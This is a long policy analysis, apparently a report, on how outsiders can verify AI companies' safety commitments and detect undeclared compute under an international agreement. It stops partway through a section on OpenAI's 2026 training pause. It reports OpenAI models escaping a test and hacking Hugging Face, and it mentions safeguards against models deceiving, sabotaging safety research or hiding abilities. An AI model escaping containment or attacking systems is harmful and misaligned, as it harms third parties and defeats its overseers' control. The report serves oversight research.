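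Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. A zero therefore means that a company published no evidence, though it may still have done the work. Zeros are least informative about weight security, because a company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them. But at least one company had published enough to score on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

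High scores should also be treated with caution, because the evidence for each point is the company's own account. Meta received credit on child protection for its partnership with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the commitments were worded so vaguely.

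Scoring companies on their own documents also depends on the companies continuing to publish them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, though IBM's rose significantly.

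### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework, describing how it would handle severe risks from its models, before the next summit, planned for France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not ... develop or deploy a model or system at all".

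The deadline was 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, found that ten of the 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had frameworks, but the Midas Project called every company's thresholds vague, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes four of the ten as partly compliant and six as having fallen short. The ITU, a United Nations agency, took these figures from the Midas Project's tracker, so they are not independent evidence.

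xAI's record shows why counting documents is not enough. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released a draft safety policy in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version in August, six months late. In the August version, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark, a rule outsiders could test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9% on it.

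The company replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objected that models that carry out tasks on their own arguably pose a greater danger of losing control. This looks like a fairly clear breach, because both the limit and the score were public. But three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI as having "substantially implemented" its framework, based on the company's own answers to a survey. The institute found the extent of implementation unclear at Google DeepMind and Meta.

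### Google's late safety report

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that Google had agreed at the White House to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than existing models, and had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and in Seoul. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

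Google published a six-page model card on 16 April 2025. The first version did not mention outside testers, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 28 April Google added that there had been some, without naming them, and it published a longer report in late June. In August 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". The lawmakers complained that Google would not confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the testers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had been among the testers.

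Whether Google broke its promises depends again on their wording. Google called the March version experimental and said that a model card would come with the full launch, which was a weak excuse, since it had opened the model to all its free users within days. But the Seoul companies promised only to "publicly report" what their models could do, without saying when, so a report that comes three weeks late still arguably fulfils the promise. The charge about testers is stronger, because the companies had also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks, and Google took five months to name the British institute. The lawmakers seem to have recognised that the wording was weak, because they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it and to publish reports on a set timetable.

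Promises can also be limited in scope. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The decision was defensible, since the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

Google's missing safety report was unusually strong evidence. A company that has published such a report has good reason to let people find it, so outsiders could confirm within days that there was none. But a company that publishes nothing about a promised test may still have carried it out.

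### California turns promises into duties

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, follow them and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them within 30 days of a material change. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

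The first public dispute began within weeks. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model.

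Outsiders could judge the first part of this defence by reading two public documents. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read them and found no ambiguity. Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could easily have clarified it before the release. The second part is much harder to judge. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

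Google had a similar dispute that month. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February it released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The company later added that it had carried out further evaluations, but it had not published them with the release. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. This suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven, because a model can also score higher when it has more time to reason.

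Since 2023 Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which Gallagher considers the strongest commitment that any leading developer had made. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the legal document would probably find that it complied, since the more detailed promises are in the voluntary one. The law permits separate documents, and Anthropic was open about having them.

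SB 53 also did not cover a larger incident, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

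ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from an American advocacy group, warned before SB 53 took effect that the law offered no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives a more positive assessment, describing the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. But it says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

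Developers must send the state confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate these risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because the published frameworks give regulators a written record to use later. That deterrent works only if somebody discovers the truth, which often only an employee could do.

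### Rules that change between versions

A framework binds a company only until the company revises it. Google's and OpenAI's military bans were short texts, so archived copies were enough to show what had changed, but safety frameworks are much longer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced each commitment from one version to the next. It then examined whether readers could learn from the company's own account of a revision which commitments had changed and in which direction.

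When companies gave an account of a revision, they left 64% of the 392 material changes unidentified. In about half of those cases, the account at least mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that sped up research substantially compared with 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x". It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and removed the figure, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Companies left 70% of weakened or removed commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

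Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, additions and strengthenings slightly outnumber weakenings, but 57 of the additions came from a single Meta revision, and the counts don't measure how much each commitment matters. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. Agreement in those checks was good on whether a commitment had changed, but weaker on whether the company had announced the change.

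SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions clearer. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. A company can meet the law's requirement to justify a material change without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every changed commitment.

Some of the changes concern the most important promise in the Seoul text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the companies with publishing fuller frameworks but says the frameworks have "weak teeth"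 because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. To outsiders, OpenAI seemed to be keeping this promise, since the team had two well-known leaders and published a paper on its experiments that December. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

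Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, publicly criticized OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, thanked him and wrote that it needed to keep improving its safety work.

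One source told Kahn that nobody had given the team a way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. The 20% also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As a hypothetical example, if that was 100 units and the company used 50, 100, 200 and 400 units over the next four years, the promise would come to 20 units, less than 3% of the 750 used.

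Kahn's sources are therefore less conclusive about the share than they first appear, because only ten months of the four years had passed and no team could have been expected to receive 20% by then. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. That would fall well short of 5% a year but could be consistent with a promise to deliver most of the compute at the end. The refused requests and the disbanding of the team are better evidence that OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise, although it could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counted.

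No public record could have shown whether OpenAI kept its compute promise. Contracts and chip orders may show how much compute a company buys, but not how it divides that compute among its teams. Outsiders also cannot see how employees spend their time, and the same researcher may work on safety one month and on a product the next. One possible remedy is compute disclosure. OpenAI could have defined the calculation when it made the promise and reported the figure each year.

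### What employees revealed

Former and current employees supplied most of what outsiders know about the 20% promise, including the refusals, which executive communicated them, and the fact that there was no agreed way to calculate the 20%. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources said access worsened after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, a disagreement that public records would not have shown either.

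Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappily may judge it harshly. The team had only about 25 members, so the six sources had probably discussed events with one another and should not count as six independent witnesses. But they agreed on a specific claim that OpenAI could have rebutted with a single number.

Outsiders can see departures more easily than internal budgets. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. Researchers change jobs for many reasons, and rivals pay well, so resignations alone are weak evidence of a broken promise. They are stronger evidence when the people who leave explain why. Daniel Kokotajlo told the news site Vox that he quit because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

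The explanations were scarce partly because OpenAI had discouraged them. Its exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, and forbade them to mention the clause. Employees who refused to sign would also lose their shares. Before May 2024, former employees' silence was almost no evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises, because many would have stayed silent even if it wasn't. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that the company had never enforced it and that it would change its paperwork.

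In 2025 two watchdogs compiled insider accounts, legal documents and press coverage in a report, "The OpenAI Files" (Fortune, 2025). California's SB 53 now forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But late amendments narrowed the group it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

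## Finding data centres and chips that nobody has declared

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise of compute for safety research, but anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a large data centre. Several researchers have therefore proposed an international agreement to cap the compute used to train frontier models, which inspectors would enforce by locating the chips. Member states would have to report their AI chips and data centres. A state that wanted to keep training above the cap would probably use chips or data centres it had not reported, known as undeclared compute.

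States have not signed an agreement to restrain AI development, so no treaty inspector has yet searched for a secret AI data centre. Evidence on how well inspectors could find one comes from researchers who locate commercial data centres, investigations into smuggled chips, and calculations of what a secret project would need. Commercial owners seldom hide their data centres, so researchers probably find them more easily than inspectors would find one that a state was hiding.

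### What a violator would need

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations in a run). Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying such an agreement. Three others set a cap on training runs, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27.

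Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimated the chips and power needed for a secret training run of 10^27 FLOP lasting about two years. An H100 chip can perform nearly 2 × 10^15 training calculations per second, and Parshall assumes that a real run achieves 40% of that. Over 740 days, one chip would complete about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the run would need about 20,000 chips. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds about 60%. The total is a continuous 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 American homes use.

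The two years are Parshall's estimate of the longest run worth starting, since a longer one would lose to a rival who began later with better chips and methods. The estimate assumes that the agreement has already slowed progress. At today's pace the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months, and finishing in that time would take more than 100,000 chips. An agreement that slowed AI research would therefore also let a violator use a smaller, less visible site.

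### Permits, announcements and photographs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database that now covers 96 large AI data centres, most of them in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually hear of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

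Local permits can show a data centre's size and owner. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and in the United States the owner normally needs an air quality permit for them. The permit lists the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest new sites increasingly have less backup than that. Permit files can also contain blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

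Satellite images then show what the company has built. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units matter most because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and number of fans, multiplies by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is the power available to the computers, from which researchers can estimate the number of chips.

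At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers with two fans each came to 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

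Photographs can also contradict what companies have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

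In both cases people already knew where the site was. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The images also do not show what is inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. A state with a secret project would not announce it or put its permits online, so inspectors would lack the clues that Epoch AI usually uses to find sites.

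In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. The researchers expect satellite images and open sources to be most useful for choosing which suspect sites to inspect. Without a right to inspect, outsiders often could not confirm what a suspect building is used for.

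### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. (Parshall's figure for that many chips would be 16 MW because it includes cooling.) A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it stands out because it needs the kind of cooling plant that usually serves much larger buildings. Smaller sites have more ordinary equipment, and there are many more of them.

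| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment seen from above | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10 MW limit rests on one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four misses are too few to establish a lower limit for detection, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more staff. But a state would also try to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect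 the larger one to be hard to hide.

Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on the cap on training compute. At the speed Parshall assumes, a site with just under 10,000 chips would need about four years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but only about a day and a half for one of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's researchers would allow. Satellites could therefore give reasonable support to an agreement with the highest proposed cap, but very little to one with the lowest.

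A violator could also divide a training run among many small sites. Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. With newer methods, groups of chips work separately for a while before combining their results, so the groups can be far apart. This takes some extra compute, but Parshall found the extra amount trivial unless there were many sites with little memory and slow connections. A run that would need a conspicuous 32 MW building could then be spread across buildings that look ordinary from above.

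### What electricity records add

Splitting the chips into smaller groups does not reduce the electricity they need. Parshall estimates that even 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They draw this power around the clock, whereas most businesses use far less at night. Parshall measures this difference with the load factor, a customer's average demand divided by its peak. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for chips in constant use.

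In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor (average power divided by peak power) above 0.9. Such a flat load is therefore strong evidence of a cluster, but about 943,000 American commercial buildings use as much power as a 16-chip cluster. If 0.8% of them also had a flat load, a search of meter records would flag about 7,500 buildings without a cluster. Even if there were 130 secret clusters and the search found them all, fewer than 2% of the flagged buildings would contain one. Inspectors could still visit every flagged building. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

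Utilities already find unusual loads of this size. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent down each line with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. These loads are similar in size to the AI loads at issue, but BC Hydro had a strong reason to search its own network because it was the victim of the theft.

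A cluster is harder to find if it is one of several loads on a large customer's meter. For the 32 MW run, Parshall looked for industrial sites where the extra load would make up no more than about a fifth of the total. Such a site must use at least 150 MW on average, and only about fifty American sites do. They are refineries, steel mills, chemical complexes, metal smelters and similar plants, all in heavily documented industries, so inspectors could visit every one.

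For a 16-chip cluster there are about 235,000 such sites, too many to visit them all. But a violator needs many clusters, and inspectors have to find only one of them. A run of 10^26 FLOP in two years would take 130 clusters. If inspectors visit a random 2.3% of the sites over those two years, or about 2,700 a year, the chance of missing every cluster is 0.977^130, about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table gives Parshall's figures for other runs, except for the last row, which extends the same arithmetic to the cap in MIRI's draft.

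| Size of run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | About 91,000 |

Spreading out helps a violator hide from satellites but makes a large run easier to find by random inspection. Small runs benefit much more, because two clusters among 235,000 sites are almost impossible to find by chance. All the figures assume that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit its site. Under a less favourable assumption about where clusters could be, the number of inspections needed each year rises to about 6,700 for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about 40,000 for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

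The 95% target is a political choice. A rational violator will cheat only if the chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If a state expected to gain nine times as much from a secret model as it would lose from discovery, inspectors would need more than a 90% chance of catching it to deter it.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about electricity data because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also draw steady power, so a 10 MW load does not identify an AI facility. Parshall largely avoids this objection by assuming that owners have declared their data centres and cryptocurrency mines and that inspectors can visit the remaining sites. On both accounts, inspectors can use electricity records to choose which sites to visit, but not to establish what is there.

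The larger weakness is that Parshall's method needs trustworthy grid data and misses sites that generate all their own power. It suits a government looking for violators among its own companies, but a state that was itself the violator could withhold or falsify the records. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing electricity data, because governments generally consider it less sensitive than other intelligence. They also note that public satellite images show the transmission lines feeding plants with power needs similar to those of data centres, such as aluminium smelters.

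Privacy also limits searches of electricity records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sued after Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with unusually high electricity use to help them find cannabis growers. Parshall expects less resistance to searches of commercial records, which American law protects less than household records.

### Customs and licence records

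Shipping chips to a data centre also creates records. The United States requires licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted to ensure that the servers did not "suddenly move to another ship".

Licence applications identify the buyer and the stated use, but smugglers do not apply for licences. Investigators therefore look for records that disagree. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries can count the same trade differently for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third port,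 so the gap justifies investigation but does not prove smuggling.

C4ADS (2026) used shipment records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It could count only chips named in the records, and it wrote that its findings almost certainly understate the total.

Any estimate of undeclared chips depends on an assumption about how many diversions nobody has noticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the indictments and press investigations of 2024 and 2025 and finds nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted or unaccounted for. The largest case is an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The second largest involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at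 least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Most of these are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI then assumed that journalists and prosecutors had noticed about a quarter of the diversion, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. Combining the two, it estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods gave similar results, but they share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The low end of that range is more than 14 times the number of chips in Parshall's 32 MW example.

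### Counting chips made and chips located

Inspectors could also compare the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number that anyone can locate. The difference would put an upper limit on how much compute a violator could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten tried this with figures from Epoch AI, which had estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

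The 15% figure is out of date and seems to be based on a different total. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the article that launched the database in November 2025, 13 American sites accounted for about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Those 2.5 million would be only about 12% of 20.2 million. Epoch AI has since added many sites, and by 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the total is an estimate. The database may also miss many sites below 100 MW, and a secret site would probably be that small.

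The 15.7 million is weaker evidence than the word "traced" suggests, because Epoch AI did not follow individual chips. According to its *Methodology* for the ownership figures, it used the revenue of Nvidia and other suppliers to estimate how many chips they had sold, then divided those chips among the buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. For example, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, and analysts estimate how much each of them buys. This is a sensible way to estimate who owns most of the world's compute, but it does not show where any particular chip is or whether its owner still has it.

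Parshall's 20,000 chips are 0.1% of 20.2 million, so a count would have to be accurate to about one part in a thousand to show that they were missing. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected an error in April 2026 in how it had subtracted one company's chips from the total. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, fifty times the size of the secret project in the example. A count based on revenue can therefore rule out a hidden programme on the scale of the largest AI companies, but not one that is just big enough to break an agreement.

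### Searching for buildings or tracking chips from the factory

An inspectorate could get a much more exact count by recording every chip when it leaves the factory and following it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would hold up better than searching for buildings. As AI methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so an agreement has to cover ever smaller sites. These are harder to find, but a small shipment of chips is no harder to register than a large one.

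Few companies would have to cooperate to track new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. If every new chip were tracked, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

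That single search would be large, because it would cover every chip already sold. The strongest argument for searching for buildings by satellite is that it can find those chips without the suspected state's permission. Tracking chips also requires the violator's cooperation if it makes its own. By Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, but its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories to track Huawei's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, but they do not examine whether a state would accept this.

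The smuggling figures are weaker evidence against tracking than they seem. They show that buyers will pay for illegal chips and that sellers' checks often fail, but nobody has tried to follow every chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart are more worried about the technology. One way to track chips is to have them report their own location, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to prevent tampering.

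Both approaches are necessary, because tracking covers future chips and searching covers existing ones. Tracking probably deserves more effort, and it is more valuable the sooner it starts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, each year of delay will multiply the stock of untracked compute by about 2.5. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn against putting most research effort into finding hidden sites, because progress there may be harder. Parshall's results give some reason to think they are too pessimistic, at least where inspectors can use grid data.

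### Signs of secret research

A secret project also needs people, at least for now. An agreement that capped only training runs would leave researchers free to find methods that do more with less compute, so MIRI's draft would also ban some research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do work relevant to frontier AI, though the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. Intelligence agencies could look for secret hiring or chip rentals in financial records. Inspectors could interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at chemical plants. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where researchers work.

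Employment records would be hard to interpret, because an unexplained change of job would be weak evidence of a secret project. Scher expects a ban to cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, so most researchers in the field would have to find other work even if every state complied. It would still be worth investigating if several well-known researchers left their jobs and nobody could say where they had gone.

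Missing publications would be even weaker evidence. When scientists in an active field suddenly stop publishing, outsiders may suspect that a government has recruited them. But under a research ban, scientists who obeyed would also stop publishing on forbidden subjects, and leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. Published papers are more useful because they can expose people who break the rules openly.

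Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this scheme. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A project spread over many sites would have more potential whistleblowers. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster needs a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice an unusual installation.

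Monitoring scientists is much more intrusive than photographing buildings. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower schemes among the least open to abuse. The measures may also stop working if AI systems can do most AI research before an agreement takes effect, because a secret project could then run with very few people and inspectors would have to find its chips.

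## Checking a company's promise to slow down

Even if a company that promises to slow down is open about its data centres, outsiders cannot see whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they were delaying some of their work. Researchers have since proposed ways to check such announcements using the company's records, its electricity supply or the models themselves.

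### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on 18 August 2026, that it had temporarily slowed down. Its models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI uses that term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.

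OpenAI had therefore paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In the first main stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the developer's software rewards its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs continued.

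Outsiders could confirm only the parts of OpenAI's slowdown that involved someone outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official saying OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra.

| OpenAI's account | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|
| Its models hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, a separate company, could have contradicted this |
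| It was delaying Astra | A White House official knew of the plan, and anyone could see that Astra was not yet available |
| It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Nothing, and OpenAI gave no dates |
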